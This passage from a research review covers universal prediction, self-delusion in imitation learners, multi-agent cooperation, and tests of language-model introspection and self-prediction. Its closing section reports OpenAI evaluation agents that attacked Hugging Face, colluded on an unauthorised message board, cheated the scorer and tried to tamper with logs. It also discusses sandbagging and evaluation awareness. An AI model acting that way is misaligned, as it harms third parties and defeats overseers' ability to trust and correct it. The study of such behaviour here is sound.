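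The trees take the agent's actions as given and predict only percepts, so the agent has no model of its own choices. It also couldn't represent a copy of itself as an opponent, because its forecasts depend on counts from its whole history and a tree looks back only a fixed number of bits. Two copies playing matching pennies would therefore be in the same position as Anna and Ben, each responding as if the other were a kind of player it isn't.

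### Networks trained on random programs

In *Learning Universal Predictors*, researchers at Google DeepMind tried to get closer to Solomonoff's mixture by training networks on the output of random programs. They used a programming language with seven instructions and an alphabet of 17 symbols. Each program ran for up to 1,000 steps with 200 memory cells and printed at most 256 symbols. Shorter programs came up more often, as in Solomonoff's prior.

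Most random programs print nothing of interest. Choosing the instructions less uniformly produced 137 times as many programs with interesting output. An idealised version of this procedure, without limits on length or running time, provably still gives a universal mixture if every program has a nonzero probability.

The experiments used Transformers, the architecture behind most language models, and four kinds of recurrent network, which read a sequence one symbol at a time and update an internal memory. Each architecture came in three sizes, and every network was trained on 64 million sequences.

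The correct predictions for Solomonoff's mixture can't be computed, so the researchers also trained networks on sequences from random context trees, for which Context Tree Weighting gives the exact Bayesian predictions. Averaged over 6,000 test sequences, the largest Transformer matched Context Tree Weighting, and the largest LSTM, a common recurrent network, matched or nearly matched it. Training can therefore produce the predictor that Monte Carlo AIXI had built in.

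The comparison for random programs is weaker. If a program with a prior probability of $2^{-40}$ printed a sequence, dominance limits the mixture's log loss on it to 40 bits. All the networks did better than these bounds. But the mixture's true loss is lower if other programs print the same sequence, so a network can beat the bound and still have a much higher loss than the mixture.

Some of what the networks learned carried over to other data. Transformers trained only on random programs became slightly more accurate on a set of 15 algorithmic tasks, including arithmetic and reversing strings. LSTMs transferred best to the context-tree sequences.

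Genewein, Grau-Moya and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Compression via Pretrained Neural Networks*, trained the networks on sequences of 256 symbols and tested them on sequences of 1,024. The LSTMs got somewhat worse on the longer sequences, and the Transformers failed badly. They suggest that this is because the Transformers had never seen the positional encodings for the later positions. Context Tree Weighting does not have this problem. Two predictors that agree almost perfectly in training can therefore disagree as soon as a history leaves the training range, and an agent's own choices may take it there.

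The networks in this study took no actions, and their forecasts had no effect on the data. None of the programs could have contained a working copy of a network, because 1,000 steps and 200 memory cells are far too few to run one. The study is good evidence that training can approximate a Bayesian mixture, but it didn't test the cases in which self-reference causes problems. Good average scores can also hide large errors in rare worlds, as Li and Teng show.

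### How close language models come

Peter Bloem continued this line of work in *Universal pre-training by iterated random computation* (2025). He confirmed that networks trained on randomly generated data can predict several other kinds of data without further training, and that larger networks do so better. He also found that these networks learn faster and generalise better when later trained on real data. The task is still passive prediction.

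Genewein and colleagues argue that ordinary language models also approximate universal prediction, because human text contains so many kinds of structure. They cite compression as evidence, since a model that predicts data well can encode it in fewer bits. Chinchilla 70B, a language model trained on text, compressed images to 48.0% of their original size and audio to 21.0%, compared with 61.7% for the specialised image format PNG and 30.3% for the audio format FLAC. The Chinchilla figures exclude the size of the model, which is about 140 times larger than the test data. Small Transformers trained on text roughly doubled the size of the images.

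*Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (2026) objects that data can be compressible because some symbols or patterns are common, and that a predictor can exploit this without giving shorter programs more weight. Good compression is therefore compatible with Solomonoff's prior but doesn't show that a predictor uses it.

There is also direct evidence that language models depart from Bayesian prediction. When the order of the data doesn't matter, a Bayesian's current forecast must equal the average of the forecasts it expects to make after the next observation. For a coin with a uniform prior over its bias, the forecast for heads is 1/2. It becomes 2/3 after heads and 1/3 after tails, which average to 1/2. According to Genewein and colleagues, Falck and colleagues found that leading language models systematically violate this rule. Genewein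 and colleagues reply that the theory predicts Bayesian behaviour only for a network that has reached the lowest possible loss.

One experiment in their review uses a predictor as an agent. Ruoss and colleagues trained a Transformer with 270 million parameters on 530 million chess positions, labelled with evaluations from the chess engine Stockfish. The network can play by choosing the move with the best predicted evaluation, without searching ahead. It reached a tournament rating of about 2,300 and solved 95.4% of a set of puzzles, although almost all of the test positions were not in its training data.

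This network has learned to evaluate positions as if Stockfish will play the rest of the game, so it may choose a move that is excellent for Stockfish but leads to a position the network can't play well. AIXI makes a similar mistake when it enters a contaminated room on the assumption that it will act well inside. Self-AIXI would instead evaluate the move using predictions of its own later play.

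### Mistaking a guess for knowledge

A network trained on transcripts of an expert can act by predicting what the expert would do next and doing it. In *Shaking the foundations*, Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021) show why this can fail if the expert knew something the transcripts leave out, as the demonstrator with the two buttons did. The network treats its own guesses as if they came from somebody who knew the answer, which Ortega and colleagues call *self-delusion*.

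In their simplest example, one of two boxes contains a prize and the other a frog, with equal probability. An expert who knows where the prize is always opens the right box. Let $\theta$ be the box with the prize and $a$ the box that the expert opens. A network that has learned these transcripts perfectly starts with a probability of 1/2 for each box. When the expert opens the left one, the network updates by Bayes's rule:

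$$P(\theta=\text{left}\mid a=\text{left})=\frac{\tfrac12\cdot1}{\tfrac12\cdot1+\tfrac12\cdot0}=1.$$

It predicts a prize with certainty, and it is right.

Now the network has to choose a box itself. It doesn't know where the prize is, so it picks left at random. The history now looks exactly as it did when the expert opened the left box. The network applies the same rule and again predicts a prize with certainty, but the correct probability is 1/2. A random choice says nothing about the boxes, so the calculation should treat it as an intervention and leave the beliefs about $\theta$ unchanged:

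$$P(\text{prize}\mid do(\text{left}))=\tfrac12\cdot1+\tfrac12\cdot0=\tfrac12.$$

A larger network or more transcripts wouldn't help, because the network's forecasts are already perfect for the expert's choices.

### A delusion that resists evidence

The false belief does no harm in the two-box game, where both boxes are equally good guesses, but it hurts performance when the agent has to learn from its results. Ortega and colleagues demonstrate this with a five-armed slot machine in which the best arm pays out 75% of the time and each of the others 25%. The expert pulls the best arm with probability 0.6 and each of the others with probability 0.1.

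Suppose the agent pulls arm 3 and gets nothing. If arm 3 is the best, an expert would have pulled it with probability 0.6 and then got nothing with probability 0.25, for a joint probability of 0.15. If a given other arm is the best, these probabilities are 0.1 and 0.75, for a joint probability of 0.075. An agent that treats its own pull as the expert's therefore doubles the odds that arm 3 is the best rather than that other arm, even though the pull failed. The table gives the factor for each case.

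| Result of the pull | Own pull treated as evidence | Own pull treated as an intervention |
|---|---|---|
| Reward | odds × 18 | odds × 3 |
| No reward | odds × 2 | odds × 1/3 |

If the agent treats its pulls as evidence, every pull makes it more confident in the arm it pulled. Three failures in a row raise the probability of arm 3 from 1/5 to 2/3.

Ortega and colleagues show three runs of 20 pulls for each method, with arm 1 always the best. When the agent treated its pulls as evidence, it settled on the right arm in one run and the wrong arm in the other two. In one of those two, it pulled arm 3 in 19 rounds and got only five rewards. When it treated its pulls as interventions, it tried more arms at first and was mostly pulling arm 1 by the end of all three runs. Six runs are only an illustration, but the factors in the table explain the difference. The agent used the exact probabilities,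 so none of its mistakes came from poor training.

### Would a self-model help?

One can view self-delusion as a missing hypothesis about the agent. The network's training data contain only informed experts, so its mixture has no hypothesis in which whoever chooses the box is guessing, even though the network itself guesses when it chooses.

Suppose instead that a tenth of the transcripts came from people who picked a box at random. After the network opens the left box, its forecast for a prize is

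$$0.9\times1+0.1\times\tfrac12=0.95.$$

This is still too high. But if the box contains a frog, the chooser can't have been an expert, and the network's forecast for any later pair of boxes drops to 1/2. An agent with a grain of truth about its own way of choosing can therefore recover from the delusion by observing its failures, while an agent that treats its actions as interventions never has the delusion.

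The two approaches conflict when an agent faces a copy of itself. Ortega and colleagues conclude that an agent can learn only from the effects of its actions, not from the actions themselves. In the twin prisoner's dilemma, the agents in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* cooperate because each treats its own choice as evidence about its copy. In Ortega and colleagues' example, the expert's choice matches the box because the expert has information that the network lacks, so the match disappears when the network takes over. Copies make the same choice because they run the same program, and this remains true while they are choosing. A network trained on transcripts would have to learn which explanation applies to a given correlation, and the transcripts may not show it.

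### Teaching with counterfactual actions

Ortega and colleagues propose a way to train a network so that it treats its own actions as interventions. It needs an expert who can answer questions during training:

1. The trainer hides a prize and tells the expert where it is, but doesn't tell the network.
2. The network predicts what the expert would do. It then picks its own action from this forecast, and the history records that action.
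3. The expert reveals what it would have done. The network's loss depends on the probability it gave to the expert's action, whatever action it took itself.
4. The environment responds to the network's action, and the network trains to predict this response in the usual way.

In the two-box game, half of the network's own choices now lead to a frog, so the network minimizes its loss by forecasting 1/2 after either choice. Ortega and colleagues call the signal in the third step *counterfactual teaching* because it concerns an action the expert would have taken but didn't.

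The resulting agent in effect uses Thompson sampling over what the expert might know, and under broad conditions its behaviour approaches the expert's.

The method doesn't work with recorded transcripts alone. Suppose the expert in a recording opened the left box, but the network picks the right one. The recording doesn't show what was in the right box. The trainer could use another recording in which the expert opened the right box, but the right box had the prize in all of those, so they would teach the network the same delusion again. Collecting more recordings doesn't solve this, and Ortega and colleagues describe learning from recordings alone as an open problem that requires assumptions about what the expert knew.

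Chatbots add another complication because a word may be evidence from the user or an action by the model. The same word should affect later forecasts differently in each case. With two possible symbols, there are eight histories of length three, but 64 if each symbol also has an "intervened" version to mark it as the model's action.

Ortega and colleagues imagine a fast-food chatbot that says cheeseburgers are on the menu. When a customer corrects it, it agrees that the menu has tacos, but when the customer asks again, it goes back to cheeseburgers. Its earlier answer is still in the conversation, and the chatbot treats that answer as evidence from someone who might know the menu. If developers later add such conversations to the training data, the false belief becomes stronger.

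The effect is small when the observations reveal what the expert knew. If the boxes were transparent, for instance, the network would see the prize, and its own choice would add no information.

### Tests on language-model agents

In several experiments, language models acted worse than their knowledge would suggest, though self-delusion isn't necessarily the cause. The review by Genewein and colleagues describes LMAct, a benchmark in which models saw up to a million tokens of expert demonstrations for six interactive tasks. The models could explain how to play noughts and crosses perfectly but often failed to do so. More demonstrations frequently made no difference, and sometimes made the models play worse.

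LMAct calls this a *knowing–doing gap*. Self-delusion is unlikely to explain the gap in noughts and crosses, because the board shows everything an expert needs to know. On a second benchmark, BALROG, models made only modest progress in six game environments, and adding images often reduced their performance. Genewein and colleagues still considered interactive performance brittle in early 2026. Newer models have since replaced those tested on both benchmarks, however, so the scores are a poor guide to current systems.

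Networks can adapt well when their training includes the consequences of their own actions. Genewein and colleagues cite AdA, an agent trained by reinforcement learning on a vast range of tasks in a simulated 3D world. It adapted to unfamiliar tasks within a few attempts, about as fast as people do. Developers of language models also use reinforcement learning after the initial training on text. This trains the model on its own actions, but without the separate signals for actions and observations that Ortega and colleagues' method uses.

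Ortega has since extended the idea to a universal mixture over whole transcripts, in which only the world's responses change the weights. He proves that the total divergence between the agent's actions and those it is meant to imitate is finite. Genewein and colleagues report that nobody has tested this proposal experimentally. A direct test could train two copies of a language model on the same tasks with hidden information, one on recordings and the other with counterfactual teaching. It could then compare the forecasts each makes after its own guesses.

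### Learning against other learners

The expert in these experiments doesn't change, but in many settings the hidden part of the environment is another agent that is also learning. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* argues that standard reinforcement learning is badly suited to these settings because it strengthens actions that worked in the past, even though the other agent may since have changed its strategy in response to them. Earlier algorithms address this by estimating how an agent's actions will affect the other agent's learning, but they often assume that the other agent doesn't do the same, which is false when both agents use such an algorithm.

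In 2024, Alexander Meulemans and colleagues trained sequence models that could observe long histories of another agent's learning. *Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients* reports that these models learned to cooperate in repeated social dilemmas when they trained with both simple learners and other models like themselves. Meulemans later became a lead author of the embedded-agent theory.

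*Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, a 2026 follow-up by Marissa Weis, Meulemans and others who developed the theory, removes the special learning algorithm. The researchers trained sequence models to play the repeated prisoner's dilemma. Each model sometimes faced another learning model and sometimes a simple strategy chosen at random, and it had to work out from the moves which kind of opponent it had. The models learned to cooperate with each other, but they ended up defecting when they trained only against other learning models or received a label that identified the opponent.

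The varied opponents matter because they teach a model to adapt within a single game, which makes it open to *extortion*. With the same payoffs as in the twin prisoner's dilemma (5, 3, 1 and 0), suppose an extortioner answers defection with defection, but answers cooperation with cooperation only 70% of the time. An opponent that always defects gets 1 per round in the long run. One that alternates gets 1.9, and one that always cooperates gets

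$$0.7\times3+0.3\times0=2.1.$$

An adaptive opponent therefore does best by always cooperating, while the extortioner gets $0.7\times3+0.3\times5=3.6$.

Two extortioners do badly against each other because one eventually fails to return the other's cooperation, and both soon defect forever, earning 1 each per round. Each can do better by giving the other a stronger reason to cooperate. Weis and colleagues find that this mutual pressure leads the trained models to cooperate. If a label identifies the opponent, the models don't need to learn to adapt during the game, so the pressure never develops.

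The agents did not need explicit self-prediction to cooperate, since they learned to do so under both training methods the researchers used. One method trains a single model to predict actions and percepts together and uses its predictions to improve the policy, much as Self-AIXI does. The other is a standard form of reinforcement learning that adjusts the policy directly, without training it to predict its own behaviour.

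These experiments don't test the kind of cooperation that embedded equilibria are meant to explain. In a repeated game, defecting now can cause the other player to defect later, so even a causal decision theorist may have reason to cooperate. A test of functional similarity would need a single-round game, played against a copy in some trials and an unrelated network in others. A model that treats its own choice as evidence of what the other player will choose should cooperate more often with the copy than with the unrelated network.

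## Tests and observations of self-knowledge in language models

AIXI never predicts its own actions, but a language model does so at every step, in a narrow sense. It computes a probability for each possible next word, and the software normally draws the word from those probabilities, so the forecast is correct by construction. A planner such as Self-AIXI must also predict what it would do several steps later, or in a situation it hasn't encountered, and ordinary training doesn't guarantee that a language model can do this.

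A model that describes itself correctly may be repeating its training text. *Looking Inward* (Binder, Chua and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of GPT-4o stating its name and developer. A model may also infer the description from its context. Researchers have asked models to report their temperature, a setting that controls how random their word choices are. According to *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026), a different model shown the same prompt and output can estimate the temperature just as accurately. The remaining possibility is *privileged access*, which means that the model has information about its internal states that an outside observer lacks.

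An accurate self-model is useful for planning whatever its source. Self-AIXI learns about its own policy purely from the record of its actions, and in Hutter's camera reply the agent also learns about itself by watching itself. Privileged access would matter most where past actions are a poor predictor of what the agent will do, such as in an unfamiliar situation or after something has changed its behaviour.

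### Predicting an answer before giving it

Binder and colleagues asked models to predict properties of answers the models had not yet given. One question quoted the words "Near the summits of Mount" and asked for the second character of the word the model would write next. If the model would write "Fuji", the right answer was "u". Other questions asked whether the model would output an even number, or whether it would choose the more profitable of two options. The model had to predict without writing out any reasoning. The researchers then checked the prediction against the model's response to the original prompt in a separate conversation.

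Before fine-tuning, the models predicted their own behaviour about as well as if they had always guessed the most common answer. Binder and colleagues fine-tuned each model on 30,000 examples of its own behaviour and tested it on new kinds of prompts. GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 32.6% to 49.4%. The improvement might have come from the examples alone, so they also fine-tuned a second model on the same kind of examples of the first model's behaviour.

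| Model whose behaviour is predicted | Accuracy of its own predictions | Accuracy of the other model |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 48.5% | 31.8% (GPT-4o) |
| GPT-4o | 49.4% | 36.6% (Llama 3.1 70B) |

Each model predicted its own behaviour better than the other model did, so the advantage can't come from one of them being more capable. More training data didn't remove the advantage either. In a separate test, GPT-4o's accuracy at predicting Llama levelled off at 35.2% after about 10,000 training examples. The oldest model, GPT-3.5, had an advantage of less than one percentage point.

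A further experiment changed GPT-4o's behaviour after it had learned to predict itself, by fine-tuning it on 1,000 answers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The fine-tuning data included no questions about hypothetical behaviour. GPT-4o's self-predictions then matched its new behaviour 35.4% of the time and its old behaviour 21.7% of the time. Self-AIXI would have needed to observe its new behaviour before its predictions reflected the change.

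Binder and colleagues suspect that the models simulate themselves. The early layers of the network would work out the answer to the quoted prompt, and later layers would pick out its second character. This would avoid the paradoxes of a predictor that forecasts its own current output, because the model simulates its answer to a different prompt. But both steps have to fit into a single pass through the network, so the model could simulate only short answers. This is consistent with the models' failures on longer outputs. Even after training, they could not beat always guessing the most common answer when asked to predict the sentiment of a film review they would write, the name of the main character in a story, or the length of a response.

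The advantage also disappeared when the models had to predict whether Llama would change its answer under pressure, for instance when a user asks "Are you sure?" Llama was correct about its own behaviour 74.5% of the time, and GPT-4o was correct about Llama's 76.5% of the time.

### Outside observers often do as well

*Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025) objects that Llama might predict itself better than GPT-4o does because the two models were trained differently, not because Llama can inspect itself. The paper compares models' stated judgements about grammar, such as whether a sentence is acceptable, with the probabilities they assign to sentences. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a model's stated judgements matched its own probabilities no better than they matched those of other models.

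Studies from 2026 disagree. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026), a model explains its behaviour, and a separate model uses the explanation to predict what the first one will do. The first model's explanations improved these predictions more than explanations by models from other families, even when those models were stronger. Part of the advantage may come from a model having access to its own written reasoning, but the Gemma 3 models, which don't write out such reasoning, also had an advantage.

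*Would this change your answer?* (2026) repeats Binder and colleagues' comparison using two small models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Each model learned from examples to predict how it would respond if a prompt were different, and also learned to predict the other model's responses. Neither model predicted its own responses better than the other model predicted them.

*Strangers to Themselves* (2026) asks models to predict how often they will show a given behaviour across a whole evaluation. When the models saw only an abstract description, their predictions had a correlation of 0.04 with the measured rates. The correlation rose to 0.19 when they saw their own past results, and to 0.24 when they saw the exact questions instead. This is less than a third of the highest correlation possible given the noise in the measurements. Claude Sonnet 4 reached 0.28 when it predicted the other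 models' behaviour from the same past results. The models also did no better with their own past results than with another model's.

Self-simulation could explain part of the disagreement, since a network can't simulate hundreds of long conversations in one pass, but it doesn't explain why the models' own explanations were more useful. For an agent that plans with a self-model, the low accuracy matters more than the lack of privileged access. Self-AIXI would plan badly if its forecasts barely correlated with its actions, but it wouldn't be harmed if an observer could predict those actions as well as it could.

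### Habits that nobody described

In early 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned models on examples of a habit, such as making risky economic choices or writing insecure code. The examples did not describe the habit, but the models could then describe it. A model trained on insecure code, for instance, could state that its code was insecure.

The training examples contained no such statement, but someone who read the same code could infer it, so the result doesn't establish privileged access. It does show that a model can form a general description of itself from examples of its behaviour without having those examples in its context.

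Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs*, looked for the smallest change to a model that produces behavioural self-awareness. A *rank-1 adapter*, which adds the product of one column and one row of numbers to a weight matrix, was enough. Adding a single fixed vector to the network's internal activity reproduced most of the adapter's effect on behaviour. Each kind of habit had a separate representation.

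This suggests that if a vector makes everything the model writes a little more reckless, it may also make the model describe itself as "reckless" when asked. The description would be true and would change if the habit did, but the model could give it without having examined its own choices. A general description also allows only rough forecasts, because an agent can know that it tends to take risks without knowing which of two particular gambles it will choose.

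### Inserted concepts

*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026; first released by Anthropic in 2025) tests self-reports by directly changing a model's internal state, using a method called *concept injection*. Lindsey records the model's internal activity when it processes a request to talk about a word, such as "dust", and subtracts its average activity for requests about other words. He then adds the resulting vector at one layer while the model processes a new prompt. In that prompt, he explains that researchers may insert "thoughts" into the network, and asks whether the model detects one and what it is about.

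Lindsey counts a trial as a success only if the model says that it detects something before it mentions the concept, and then identifies the concept correctly. This excludes trials in which the model could have inferred the concept from its own writing, for example by noticing that it keeps mentioning dust. With the concept inserted at the best layer and strength, Claude Opus 4.1, then one of Anthropic's most capable models, succeeded in about 20% of trials. When nothing had been inserted, none of the models Anthropic had released gave a false alarm in 100 trials.

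The yes-or-no question matters because a vector can make a model say a word even if the model has no information about its own state. If the vector for "love" makes a model finish the sentence "I am thinking about" with "love", the answer is correct but trivial. To answer yes, the model must also connect the disturbance with the question. The vectors did not make the model say yes more often to unrelated questions, so the result was not just a general bias toward yes.

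Another of Lindsey's experiments concerns past actions. The researchers put an out-of-place word, such as "bread", into the conversation as if the model had written it. When asked about the word, Opus 4.1 typically called it an accident. But if they also inserted the concept of bread into the model's activity from before the word appeared, the model said it had meant to write it.

AIXI has no equivalent of this check. Hardened AIXI has one only because it recalculates its past choices, whereas Opus 4.1 seems to use its earlier internal states. The experiment also shows that anyone who can alter those states can defeat the check by making the model report that it chose an action it never chose.

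### Detecting a disturbance

A system can accurately report a disturbance without using a model of itself. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, point out that a simple rule could print "my activations were altered" whenever the activity exceeded a threshold. To distinguish unusual input from interference inside the network, they added trials in which they told the model in the prompt that it was obsessed with some concept but did not directly alter its activations.

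Lindsey's basic result had held in Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen3-32B, but both models often reported an inserted thought in these new trials. Singh and colleagues then added a third possible answer, that someone had manipulated the text. Llama performed near chance and tended to answer that someone had interfered with its activity, while Qwen mostly answered that nothing had happened. They conclude that the models may detect only that something is unusual.

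Lederman and Mahowald (2026) reach a similar view in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, based on a larger replication with 821 concepts and two of the largest open models. Depending on the layer, Qwen3-235B reported an insertion in 4% to 54% of coherent trials, but it named the right concept in at most 14%. Of its 4,733 wrong guesses, 75% were "apple", which was also Llama 3.1 405B's most common wrong guess. The wrong guesses had little to do with the inserted concepts, so the models were probably filling in a default word after detecting a disturbance.

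Even detection was less specific than it looked. In 29% of trials at one of the best settings, inserting a concept made Qwen report that it felt as though it had hands. Qwen reported inserted thoughts more often than that, so Lederman and Mahowald still think it has some genuine ability to detect them.

In the newest study, *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026) give a model nine numbered sentences, disturb its internal activity during one of them, and ask it which one. They also train a *linear probe*, a simple external classifier that takes the network's activity as input, to identify the sentence. Random guessing would be right 11.1% of the time.

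| OLMo 3 32B, strongest setting | Probe | Model's answer |
|---|---|---|
| After 8.4 billion words or word parts of training | 98.3% | 11.1% |
| Finished base model | 99.1% | 89.6% |

The model learned to report the disturbance's location long after that information had become easy to read. Some of that information was present before training, since a probe reading a network with random weights identified the location correctly 37.2% of the time. A disturbance leaves a trace because each layer passes its activity on to the next. Rubin and colleagues conclude that reporting such a trace doesn't imply a broader ability to inspect internal computation. The trained model's accuracy also depended heavily on the setting, falling to 37.7% when they disturbed layer 6 instead of the first layer.

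Lindsey found that base models, which had only the initial training on text, could not reliably detect inserted concepts. OLMo's high score is consistent with this, because the model is told in its prompt that one or more sentences may have been altered and only has to choose a number.

Unlike AIXI, these models can therefore treat interference with their own processing as an event in the world and sometimes report it. But the clean-up robot needs to predict future interference, and the models name the affected sentence after the interference has happened, which doesn't require a prediction.

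### Games against a copy

A model with a good self-model might use it to predict what a copy of itself will do. In *The AI in the Mirror*, Long and Teplica (2025) had models play a *public goods game* for 20 rounds. In each round, both players receive 10 points and decide how many to put into a common pot. The pot grows by 60%, and the players share it equally. A player therefore gets back only 0.8 points for each point contributed, but if both contribute everything, each ends the round with 16 points instead of 10.

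Some models were told only that they were playing "another AI agent", while others were told that they were playing themselves. In the two-player games, the second statement was false, because GPT-4o was playing Claude Sonnet 4. When both models were instructed to be selfish, being told that they were playing themselves raised their contributions by about three points per round. When both were instructed to put the common good first, it lowered GPT-4o's contributions by more than two points and Sonnet's slightly. With reworded instructions and no reminders about the opponent, most of the differences shrank to less than one point, and some changed direction.

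In a third study, by Long and Teplica, four instances of the same model actually played together. When told to favour the group, Sonnet 4 contributed up to 2.5 points more if it was also told that the others were copies. GPT-4o showed no significant difference. The players were copies in every game, whether or not they were told so, so the study measured the effect of that information and not the models' ability to recognise themselves. The game was also repeated, so a model might contribute to encourage later contributions.

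Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, removed this second explanation by using a single round of the prisoner's dilemma. They told the model how similar the other player was to it, from 0% to 100%. With no mention of similarity, eight of the nine models defected essentially every time. As the score rose, six of them moved from always defecting at 0% to always cooperating at 100%, with most of the change complete by 80%.

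The other three models behaved differently. GPT-5.4 mini defected at every score, usually because it treated the other player's choice as independent of its own. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated in 70% of games at a score of 80%, but returned to defecting at higher scores. The older GPT-4o seemed to choose largely at random at every score.

In their written reasoning, the models interpret the score in different ways. Most often, they treat it as the probability that the other player will make the same choice, and assume that the other player will otherwise defect. With the payoffs used earlier for the twin prisoner's dilemma (5, 3, 1 and 0), a score of $X$ then makes cooperation worth $3X$ and defection worth 1, so cooperating is better when $X$ is above $1/3$. A few models assume that the other player will otherwise do the opposite, which gives the earlier threshold of $5/7$. Two evidential reasoners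 given the same score can therefore make different decisions when it lies between $1/3$ and $5/7$.

Embedded Bayesian agents reason this way too, but they would have to learn the belief about similarity that the prompt supplies here. Some models cooperated even when told that a score existed but was unavailable, and Gemini and Claude responded to scores that came from random noise. When the models judged similarity themselves by reading another model's reasoning, they consistently rated it as very similar. Kundu and colleagues provide good evidence that models can use a statement about similarity, and some evidence that the models' own estimates of it are unreliable.

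A more direct test would reward two copies for choosing the same option without communicating, since each would have to work out what the other would choose. Binder and colleagues tested coordination between copies and found no clear improvement from training a model to predict itself.

### Agents that studied their scorer

Controlled tests limit what a model can see and do. In July 2026, a large group of OpenAI agents went beyond such limits during a cybersecurity evaluation and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Two staff members of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI investigating the incident. According to METR's introduction to their report, reprinted by beSpacific (2026), OpenAI removed no information important to their conclusions except where the report notes it.

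*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents shared an unauthorised message board, although each ran in its own isolated environment. Within four hours they had found a way to cheat that worked across the whole evaluation. They then worked together for several days to get the scoring system to accept cheated results, and tried to tamper with logs.

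The designers had relied on something like the two tapes in Hutter's model, but the agents found another channel, and each agent's environment came to include many other agents that read its messages and replied. A theory that describes each agent alone with its task would have left out most of what happened. The agents also understood their situation well enough to know that something was scoring them and might reject a cheat.

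*Evaluation awareness* is a model's knowledge that it is being tested. A model can have it without access to its internal states, because training text describes many benchmarks and a task often contains clues that it is a test. Evaluation awareness can make a model's behaviour during testing a poor guide to its behaviour elsewhere. METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) rates incidents by how far an agent exceeded its instructions and how much it deceived people. It lists "unwanted metagaming", roughly unwelcome reasoning about the test itself, as a form of deception. Bozoukov and colleagues worry that models that know their own habits could hide their abilities from evaluators. Binder and colleagues tested whether self-prediction training made models better at deliberately underperforming in this way, and found no clear improvement.

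The agents' interest in the scorer doesn't show that they could predict their own choices. An agent can want to manipulate its score without a self-model, as with the agent that holds a photograph in front of its camera. It can also describe the scoring system correctly and be wrong about what it will do an hour later. To test whether agents can predict their choices, researchers would need to pause an agent early in a long task, ask what it will do, and compare its answer with what it does. *Strangers to Themselves* comes closest to this test. Its models predicted their behaviour in agentic tasks from the opening state alone. Their predictions were weak, but a long interaction may be hard for any observer to forecast from its first step.
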